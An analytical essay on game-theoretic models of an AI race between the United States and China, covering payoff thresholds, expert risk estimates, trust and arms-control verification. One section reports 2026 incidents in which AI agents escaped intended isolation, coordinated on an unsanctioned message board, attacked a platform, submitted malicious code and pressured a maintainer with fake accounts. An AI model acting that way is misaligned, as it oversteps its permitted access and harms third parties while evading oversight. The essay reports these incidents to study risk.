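Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They lower P to 1 because of the dangers of a mutual race, which leaves the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. They then lower T to 3 because racing alone may not bring a decisive advantage. T now equals R, and they conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

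That is true only in the strict sense. A country still never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races, so a cautious government might race anyway. A country has a positive reason to hold back when its rival does only if T is below 3. They also leave S at 0, although they note elsewhere that losing would be much less frightening if the winner couldn't dominate the loser. If S rose above 1, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

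The effect is easier to see in the W, L, D model. The next table keeps D at −9 and the catastrophe probability at 2%, but makes winning and losing matter a tenth as much.

| One country's payoff | W = 1, L = −0.5 | W = 0.1, L = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| T: it alone races | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| P: both race | 0.065 | −0.16 |
| R: neither races | 0 | 0 |
| S: it alone holds back | −0.67 | −0.23 |

With the smaller prize, racing alone is worse than leaving ASI unbuilt, and the game changes from Deadlock to a stag hunt. A country that holds back while its rival races now does only 0.07 worse than if it had raced too, compared with 0.74 under the larger prize.

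This works only if the danger doesn't shrink along with the prize. If AI were too weak to dominate a rival, it might also be too weak to cause a catastrophe. If D were also divided by ten, every payoff would be a tenth of its original size, and the game would be Deadlock again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can answer that some catastrophes don't require one overwhelmingly powerful system. For example, competition might lead people to hand over control to AI little by little, or a series of smaller disruptions might weaken society until it collapsed.

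### When a small lead could grow

The best reply to the claim that rivals catch up is RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), which simulated two competing economies, one of which began with a lead of 3 to 24 months in AGI. The leader could use its better AI to improve AI further, learn from wider use, and earn money to buy more hardware. Across 4,000 runs with different assumptions, the gap eventually closed in only about a fifth. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

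An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. In most of the remaining 4%, the leader spent its extra income on hardware that the follower couldn't match. If there was no intelligence explosion, a follower that waited until the leader was five times richer before trying to slow it down could often prevent the hundredfold gap. If there was one, a medium-strength effort to restrict the leader's hardware and research succeeded only 6% of the time.

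These shares depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not estimates of what will happen. Sytsma let the technology gap grow or shrink by itself at a rate between −0.30 and 0.50 a year, with every rate equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so most runs assumed an intelligence explosion. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it. The simulations are good evidence that an intelligence explosion could make a short lead permanent, but not that an explosion will occur. A hundredfold gap also doesn't refute Fearon's argument, since the American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's.

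Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum considered the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which is easier to imagine in late 2026 than when they wrote because AI does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think that rapid self-improvement would make AI harder to control, and that a country that loses control of its AI gains no decisive advantage.

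### Racing gladly, or competing without a sprint

A government with Deadlock preferences would race, and would not want a ban even if China were certain to comply. But it would still have reason to invest in safety. In the first example, lowering the catastrophe probability from 2% to 1% raises the value of a mutual race from 0.065 to about 0.16. So both countries could gain by sharing safety research or agreeing on tests, if this didn't slow them down too much.

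If a government doubts that building ASI first would bring a decisive advantage, it would keep developing AI and spreading it through its economy, but would not hurry to be first. Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argued in Lawfare in May 2026 that AI, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the competition to a marathon and scores each country by its gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this measure, a country that handles accidents well could beat one with slightly better models.

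Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy applies similar thinking to defence. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They also want to keep as many options open as possible, however AGI arrives.

In the W, L, D model, resilience makes L less negative, which by itself also makes a mutual race more attractive. If L increases from −0.5 to −0.1 while W stays at 1, the limit for Deadlock rises from 2.7% to about 4.8%. To reduce the temptation to race alone, resilience must also lower W, so the rival has to be hard to dominate too. The United States would therefore have some reason to welcome Chinese defences that most American strategists would prefer to defeat.

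Governments would also have to believe that the prize is small. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

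## How the danger and the prize decide which game is played

A government that fears catastrophe enough will hold back if its rival does, and one that wants to win enough will race anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates the threshold between the two. It builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competitors skimp on safety to get ahead, but it allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on ASI, and a third co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*. Their conclusion favours a moratorium, so the assumptions behind it deserve checking.

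### Four quantities and four outcomes

Two countries choose once between racing and holding back. If a racing country finishes first, there is a 15% chance that its ASI escapes control. If a country that held back finishes first, there is no such chance, but holding back makes it slower. The result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the countries are level.
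- The winner's advantage, v, is how much better it is to finish first than second. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − v, so the loser gets nothing when v is 1.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, falls on both countries, whichever of them caused it. Each then gets −C.
- The uncertainty, σ, is how hard it is to predict the winner from the capability gap.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader finishes first with probability

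1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a country that holds back has the same effect as gaining 0.15 in capability. If the two countries are equally capable and σ is 0.1, this raises the racing country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 82%.

Let p be a country's own chance of finishing first when both make the same choice, r the 15% risk from racing, and b = r/σ. A country whose rival holds back does better to hold back too if

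C > v(1 − p)(1 − e^(−b))/r − 1.

If its rival races, it does better to hold back if

C > v(1 − r)(1 − p)(e^b − 1)/r − 1.

Each country has its own pair of thresholds, because the leader and the laggard have different values of p. Roussel and colleagues combine these thresholds into four outcomes, which they call worlds. In *Preemption*, the only equilibrium is for both to race. In *Trust*, both racing and both holding back are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In *Subversion*, the leader holds back and the laggard races. In *Safe Harmony*, both hold back.

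### When the countries are level

Suppose the winner takes everything (v = 1), σ is 0.1 and neither country is ahead. If both hold back, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A country that races alone finishes first 82% of the time and gets 0.85 − 0.15C on average when it does, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two expected payoffs are equal when C is about 1.6, which is the first threshold. The second threshold is about 8.9.

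| One country's payoff | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: it alone races | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| R: both hold back | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P: both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| S: it alone holds back | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both countries race. When C is 5, it is a stag hunt, and whether the countries hold back depends on whether each trusts the other to do the same. When C is 10, each country does better by holding back, no matter what its rival does.

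These values of C are easier to judge against a safe defeat, which is worth 0 when v is 1. A C of 0 would then mean that catastrophe is no worse than defeat, and a C of 1 would mean that catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it. People who would rather die than live under the other side's rule have a C below 0 and will always race. Someone who thinks defeat is survivable and extinction is the end of everything could easily have a C above 10.

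Chicken never appears with these numbers. It requires a second racer to add a lot of danger, and here the chance of catastrophe only rises from 12% to 15% when the second country joins in. (It is 12% with one racer because the country that holds back may still finish first.)

### A leader and a laggard

A capability gap of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of finishing first if both countries make the same choice. The leader then gains little from racing alone, which raises its chance to 97% but brings the 15% risk. The laggard gains much more, since racing alone raises its chance from 12% to 38%. These are the payoffs when C is 2:

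| | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| It alone races | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| It alone holds back | 0.51 | −0.26 |

In Subversion, which occurs when C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader does better to hold back and the laggard does better to race, whatever the other does. The leader still wins 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

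Below 1.35, both countries race. The laggard has the preferences of a Prisoner's Dilemma and races whatever the leader does. The leader has those of a stag hunt and would hold back if the laggard did, even if catastrophe were no worse than defeat. Above 3.56, the leader holds back whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to hold back as long as the leader does, so neither needs to trust the other.

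A lead therefore removes the problem of trust but creates a problem of temptation for the country behind. The two formulas imply that the stag hunt disappears when the gap reaches about 0.13, at which point the leader would win 79% of the time if both countries moved at the same pace. Nobody knows whether the American lead is larger or smaller than that, because Epoch AI measures it in months and there is no agreed way to convert months into a value of Δ.

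The laggard's restraint also looks fragile. When C is 4, a laggard that holds back gives up a small chance of victory and accepts an 88% chance of losing. A government might agree to this if it believed the numbers, but its generals could easily argue against it.

### A smaller prize or a less predictable race

Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, v is 0.7, and two evenly matched countries can trust each other to hold back at a much lower C. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect.

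| Two level countries | Racing is dominant below | Holding back is dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| v = 1, σ = 0.1 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
| v = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C = 0.81 | C = 5.91 |
| v = 1, σ = 0.2 | C = 0.76 | C = 2.16 |

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but in their formulas one country always builds it. A larger σ only makes the race more like a lottery, so that racing alone raises the chance of winning to 68% instead of 82% for a country level with its rival. That is a good reason to expect more restraint when extra speed adds little to a country's chance of winning. Doubt about whether ASI can be built would instead make both the prize and the danger less likely, and it might leave the comparison between them unchanged.

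The 15% figure is both the chance of catastrophe and the speed that a country gains by racing. Lowering it to 5% makes racing safer but also less useful, and the thresholds become 2.9 and 5.2. Lowering only the danger, while keeping the lone racer's chance of winning at 82%, gives thresholds of 6.8 and 32. The second calculation seems closer to what optimists about safety believe, since they think a country can go fast without much risk. By their estimate, catastrophe has to be far worse than defeat before restraint makes sense.

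The assumption that holding back removes all risk also favours restraint. If a slow, careful project still had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7 and the upper one from 8.9 to about 14.

### What holding back means

Roussel and colleagues recommend a moratorium, but in their formulas, even when both countries hold back, one of them still builds ASI and wins the race. Abraham and colleagues treat restraint in much the same way, as a slower and safer path to AGI. In Papenhausen's *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, restraint means that nobody builds ASI.

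| Model | If both hold back | If one holds back alone | Can a mutual race be better than mutual restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | One country builds AGI, with less risk | It may finish first, but both still bear the full cost of the rival's haste | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | One country builds ASI, with no risk | It may finish first, and then there is no catastrophe | No |
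| Papenhausen | Nobody builds ASI | Its rival is certain to finish first | Yes, if losing is less bad than winning is good |

Several disagreements that seem to be about AI come from these definitions. One is whether the fear of coming second is a reason to race against a rival that holds back. It is a reason if somebody will build ASI anyway, but not if both countries keep to a ban.

The definitions also determine whether holding back alone can ever be rational. Roussel and colleagues find that it can, because a careful country has an 18% chance of beating an evenly matched rival that races, and the world is then safe. In the RAND model, a careful winner gets no such benefit, since the harm falls on everyone as soon as either country accelerates. Papenhausen gives the careful country no chance of winning. He finds that Harmony would arise only if catastrophe were certain, though he adds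 in a comment that it could arise under a much wider range of conditions if a losing country's ASI could also escape control. Joining the race would then add a second source of danger.

One can adapt the model of Roussel and colleagues to a true ban by assuming that countries that hold back stop building ASI completely, instead of building it more slowly. Suppose that the present world, without ASI, is worth 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. A country that breaks the ban while its rival complies is sure to finish first and gets 0.85 − 0.15C, so it is tempted to cheat if C is below about 2.3. The limit was 1.6 with slower building, and it is higher under a ban because the rival has stopped completely. Above 2.3, the game is a stag hunt however large C becomes, because a country that holds back alone is certain to lose and does nothing to make its rival's project safer.

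This result depends heavily on how much a government values the world as it is. The limit falls to 1 if the present is worth 0.7 and rises to about 3.7 if it is worth 0.3. A country that expects to decline without ASI has more reason to break a ban than one that is doing well, even if both fear catastrophe equally. The declining country might still accept a slower race, because that would leave it a chance to win.

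### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Roussel and colleagues chose 15% as a reasonable figure for a group of disasters that includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction. They based it on surveys of researchers, none of which gave that exact number. They note that median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5%, that between 38% and 51% of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that an older survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

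That large survey took place in 2023 and reached 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the likelihood of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The result does not depend much on the wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and the median was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other.

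The lower threshold depends heavily on which average is used. If the lone racer's chance of winning stays at 82%, the threshold is 6.8 at a 5% risk and 1.4 at a 16.2% risk. A government that gave every researcher's answer equal weight should use the mean, since its expected loss depends on the mean probability. But officials may instead rely on the researchers they already agree with.

A more recent survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives separate forecasts for slow and fast AI progress. In May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is fast enough for AI to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed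 that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a catastrophe of that size.

The 10% figure is the more relevant one for a race to ASI, because a successful race by definition involves rapid progress. It may still be too low for this purpose, because it excludes an AI takeover that kills fewer than a tenth of the world's people.

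An earlier study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, found a much wider gap among 22 forecasters and experts who were trying to work out why they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly people with strong forecasting records, gave 0.12%. The next table uses such figures in the model for two level countries, with v at 1 and the lone racer's chance of winning still at 82%.

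| Chance of catastrophe from racing | Racing is dominant below | Holding back is dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptical forecasters) | C = 320 | C = 1,450 |
| 2% (median expert, slow progress) | C = 18 | C = 84 |
| 10% (median expert, rapid progress) | C = 2.9 | C = 15 |
| 15% (Roussel and colleagues) | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 20% (worried specialists) | C = 0.9 | C = 6.0 |

The forecasts cover everything that might happen this century, while the model requires the risk from a single rushed project. Still, they show how little the model can determine by itself. A sceptic and a worried specialist could agree that the gap between defeat and extinction is a hundred times the gap between victory and defeat. Their different forecasts would still put the sceptic in a Prisoner's Dilemma and lead the specialist to refuse to race under any circumstances.

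Other surveys seem to give more extreme results because their questions are different. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 272 experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and no government would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid that. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. That doesn't show how likely the other 97% think it is, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about harm that AI is already doing.

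Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked, and there is no scientific way to work out the odds. The audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% before the discussion began. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the risk at 99% or more. It also points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society.

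### What the incidents of 2026 add

Several AI systems acted outside their limits in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. In a British government test the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

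These incidents are good evidence that leading companies can lose control of their systems for a while, and that a developer's belief that its agents are isolated is not very reliable by itself. They are weaker evidence about ASI. People stopped the agents, and newer Claude models attacked less often when the British testers repeated their scenario. A much more capable system might be harder to stop, or its makers might have learned from the earlier failures. The incidents should raise most people's estimate of the risk, but a government cannot determine from them whether to raise its estimate from 2% to 5% or to 30%.

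Some experts have become more worried. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In September, a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). More than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The Forecasting Research Institute finished collecting its forecasts on 10 June, before the July incidents, so its panel might give higher numbers now.

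### Fear on one side only

Governments act on the danger they believe in, which may be very different from the real danger. Roussel and colleagues accept this and argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several countries then founded. This evidence shows that more people are paying attention, but a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk without giving up anything. None of it shows whether any government's C is above 1.6.

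Believing in the danger isn't enough to make people stop, either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, cites two people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei estimates a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Elon Musk calls AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen even without him. In a stag hunt, Musk's reason makes sense for a player who expects the others to race.

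The model gives both countries the same C, but they could disagree. Suppose they are evenly matched, and the United States puts C at 5 and China at 1. Both then race, as in the RAND model when only one country fears the danger enough. If American fears grew until C reached 10, the United States would hold back while China raced. China would then finish first 82% of the time, while the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 15% to 12%. An American official who understood this might prefer that the American public not become more frightened unless the Chinese public did too.

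If one country is ahead, mutual restraint depends more on the laggard's fears than on the leader's. With a capability gap of 0.2, both countries hold back if the leader puts C above 1.35 and the laggard puts it above 3.56. Both would therefore hold back if the leader put C at 2 and the laggard put it at 4, but only the leader would if those values were swapped. So if China is behind, persuading Beijing that ASI is dangerous does more for mutual restraint than persuading Washington.

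Governments could also agree about how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree about how likely it is. Suppose both put C at 10, but one expects slow progress and accepts the median expert's 2%, while the other expects rapid progress and accepts the 10%. The first has the preferences of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second has those of a stag hunt. They would disagree about whether to race because they disagree about how soon AI will surpass people.

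Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will still have reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate on the basis of "common knowledge of the global risks". Common knowledge means that both sides know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Joint research on how AI systems fail could help create it, because scientists from both countries would see the same evidence and each government would know that the other had seen it.

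### Sharing the benefits

Changing the prize may be easier than changing what governments fear. If the leader shares enough of its gains, finishing second becomes less bad, which lowers v and every threshold. With a capability gap of 0.2, the laggard holds back against a restrained leader when C is above 3.56. That threshold drops to about 2.2 if v falls to 0.7, and to about 0.8 if v falls to 0.4.

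*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), proposes a bargain of this kind, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous line of research. Their example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power through the International Atomic Energy Agency. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think the civilian help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that nuclear protection from the United States and other allies also played a part, and that critics blame the civilian help for spreading weapons technology.

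Stafford and Trager argue that paying the laggard in cash to stop racing often fails. The laggard can take one large payment and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up, and the laggard, foreseeing this, refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. It also saves the two countries from making the same discoveries twice and lets the laggard avoid mistakes the leader has already made.

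The bargain depends on the size of the gap. If ordinary AI advances bring only modest benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded to stay out. If those advances are valuable and the prize for finishing first is large, the leader will make a deal only if the laggard is close enough to threaten it. In some cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small. Neither side needs perfect inspections, because a leader that hid some of its discoveries would usually have to keep them out of its commercial products too, and would lose money as a result.

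The nuclear comparison is weakest on what to share. Power stations and bombs use related knowledge, but inspectors can tell them apart, and reactor fuel needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb. An AI model that is good at designing medicines or writing software may also be good at building the next AI model. Sharing such a model would give the laggard less reason to race but would also make it a stronger competitor. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, closing the gap has mixed effects. With C at 2.5, it turns Subversion into a stag hunt, so both countries might hold back. With C at 5, two countries that would both have held back now need to trust each other to do so.

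American policy has mostly gone the other way. Besides restricting chips, the government in June 2026 ordered a suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Such measures may preserve the American lead, but China can also infer from them how it would be treated if it came second. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States first make its own victory certain and then offer China a share of the benefits. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, China should doubt that offer because it would no longer have any way to enforce it.

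## How sure each side must be that the other has stopped

In a stag hunt, a government that wants the race to end may still have good reason to join it, because its best choice depends on how likely its rival is to hold back. The payoffs determine how high that probability must be for holding back to be the better choice.

### The trust threshold

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. A country that holds back then has an expected payoff of

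pR + (1 − p)S,

and a country that races has an expected payoff of

pT + (1 − p)P.

Holding back is better if

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what the country gains by holding back alongside a restrained rival. The right side is what it loses by holding back while the rival races. Each is weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

p > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

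With the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman seem to have intended, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. The threshold is 1/(8 + 1), or about 11%. A government with these payoffs should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race, as long as it puts the chance that the rival will hold back above 11%.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect. They reason that the threshold falls as mutual restraint becomes better compared with a mutual race. But the difference between those two outcomes, R − P, doesn't appear in the formula. If T is 9 instead of 2 and S is −9 instead of 0, R − P stays the same, yet the threshold rises to 10/11, or 91%. For the threshold to be low, racing alone must be much worse than mutual restraint, and showing restraint while the other side races must be only slightly worse than a mutual race. The second condition is hard to reconcile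 with their assumption that ASI would put the loser at the winner's mercy.

### Just inside the stag hunt

Papenhausen's model, with its payoffs W for winning, L for losing and D for catastrophe, shows how the threshold depends on the danger. If losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −W), then

R − T = (1 − q)|D| − qW

P − S = qW.

Adding these leaves (1 − q)|D|, so the threshold is

qW / [(1 − q)|D|].

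This is the expected value of winning divided by the expected harm from catastrophe. The next table assumes that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Catastrophe probability | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 11% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

When the risk is below 10%, the formula gives a required confidence above 100%, so no amount of trust is enough and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 11% the game is a stag hunt, but a government must be 90% sure that its rival has stopped before it holds back. Governments are rarely that sure, so it will usually race, just as it would in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody can estimate the risk to the nearest percentage point, so a government near the boundary can't tell which game it is in, but knowing would hardly change what it does.

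In the earlier example, with W at 10, D at −90 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, lowering L from −10 to −100 leaves the game a stag hunt but raises the threshold from 44% to 81%. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory as Aschenbrenner does can therefore accept that the race is a stag hunt and still have a strong case for racing.

The threshold also varies widely among the stag hunts that the other models produce. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, it is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the cost c, which comes to 53% in the example with a gain of 1.6 and a cost of 3. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, it is about 20% for two level countries when the cost of catastrophe is 5. Showing that the race is a stag hunt is therefore only part of the case for restraint.

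### When neither side knows what to expect

A government with no idea what its rival will do might treat both choices as equally likely, and would then hold back if the threshold was below 50%. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the equilibrium such a player would choose *risk-dominant*. Mutual restraint is always the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, but it is risk-dominant only if R − T is greater than P − S. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that requires a catastrophe probability above 18%. Between 10% and 18%, both countries would prefer to stop together, but racing is the safer choice for a government that can't predict its rival.

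Small disagreements about the danger can make this more than a rule of thumb. Suppose a government puts the risk at 12%. It must worry that its rival puts the risk at 9%, sees a Prisoner's Dilemma and races. A government that puts the risk at 14% must worry that its rival puts it at 12% and so fears facing a government at 9%. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that this chain of doubts can lead both players to the risk-dominant choice, even when their estimates are almost the same. In this example, both would race if their estimates were below about 18%.

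A government must also consider how much its rival trusts it. Suppose Washington is 95% sure that Beijing would stop if it trusted the United States, but only 80% sure that Beijing does trust it. Washington can then be only about 76% sure that Beijing will stop, which is too low if the threshold is 90%.

### Building trust through costly gestures

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states overcome such doubts in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, some states have the preferences of a stag hunt and will return cooperation, while others have those of a Prisoner's Dilemma and will exploit it. Neither side can tell which kind the other is, and promises don't help because both kinds would make them.

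A trustworthy state can instead make a gesture that an untrustworthy one would consider too great a sacrifice. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing is trustworthy. Beijing then does something that a trustworthy government would certainly do and an untrustworthy one would do only one time in ten. Washington's confidence should rise to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.04), or 94%. If an untrustworthy government would do it half the time, Washington's confidence should rise only to 75%. The gesture must therefore be large enough to deter an untrustworthy state from making it, but small enough for a trustworthy state to survive if its rival exploits the gesture.

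Kydd's main example of success is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted deeper cuts in intermediate-range missiles than the United States had to make, withdrew from Afghanistan and announced large one-sided cuts in Soviet forces. Western leaders who had dismissed his words came to believe him. But Gorbachev could safely make these concessions because the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons to protect it.

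In a race to ASI, a pause that a country can quickly reverse is fairly safe, but it is weak evidence that the country means to stop, since one that planned to cheat could pause just as safely. Permanently giving up a large share of its advanced chips would be much more convincing. But if a delay of a few months could mean permanent defeat, any sacrifice large enough to convince a rival might also be too dangerous to make.

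Katzke and Futerman think it might be enough for the two governments to show each other that they are rational, because a rational government in a stag hunt has no reason to break an agreement that its rival is keeping. But a rational government with the preferences of a Prisoner's Dilemma does have a reason to break it, so each side needs evidence of either what the other wants or what it is doing.

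### Why rivals refuse inspections

Inspections can provide the second kind of evidence. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing has a secret ASI project, and its trust threshold is 90%. If inspectors would find such a project three times out of four and never raised a false alarm, a clean report would raise Washington's confidence that Beijing has stopped from 70% to 90%. If Washington started with only 30% confidence, inspectors would need to find a secret project about 95% of the time for a clean report to reach the threshold. If the threshold were 44%, Washington's initial 70% confidence would be enough without inspections.

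In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states seldom agree to inspections that would save them the cost of an arms race. In their model, one state decides whether to let inspectors in and can secretly invest in arms. The other can respond by arming, attacking or ending the deal.

For an agreement to work, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that neither side expects to gain from it. But they must not learn so much that their own government would rather use the information to attack, or to win the arms race, than keep the agreement. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to look for one banned weapon may also find out how to destroy the base.

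Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see a cheat arming and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would risk nothing by signing. Monitoring would not need to be perfect, because both sides would save the cost of the race. The enormous prize in a race to ASI therefore doesn't by itself rule out an agreement. The harder problem is that inspectors would see more than whether a state was cheating.

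The history of arms control supports this explanation fairly well. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wanted them so that it could monitor Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count from outside the shipyards. Coe and Vaynman's cases, which also include the Cold War, cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is at least common.

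Their model also suggests why an ASI ban would be harder to check than many earlier agreements. A state needs closer monitoring if it could arm quickly or if a small violation would matter a great deal, as Aschenbrenner fears it would under a ban. Inspections are also more dangerous for a state that normally keeps more secret, so they would probably be riskier for China than for the United States.

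### What makes a technology easy to inspect

Some technologies avoid much of this difficulty. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, nearly all of which also had civilian uses. They found that it matters how easily an outsider can *distinguish* military from civilian use, because this determines how closely inspectors must look. It also matters how *integrated* the technology is, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, because this determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

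| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Possible with spying or limited inspections: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Possible with close inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones |

Civilian nuclear plants can make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept this partly because inspecting a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Inspectors of cyber weapons would need to look just as closely, but would see far more that was unrelated to the agreement.

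A technology can also move from one cell to another. In 1964, talks on freezing the number of missiles failed because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

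Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems look alike from outside, and inspectors who examined the software could learn about many other weapons and products. They suggest limiting how states use AI rather than what they build, but accept that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That might work for drones, but a response after someone had lost control of ASI would probably come too late.

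Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but they make an exception for ASI. They think an ASI project would be easy to distinguish because it would need the largest data centres, and that it would have few other uses because nobody would yet depend on ASI. They also say the countries could reduce the risk of exposing secrets by keeping the computers that train ASI apart from those that run military AI.

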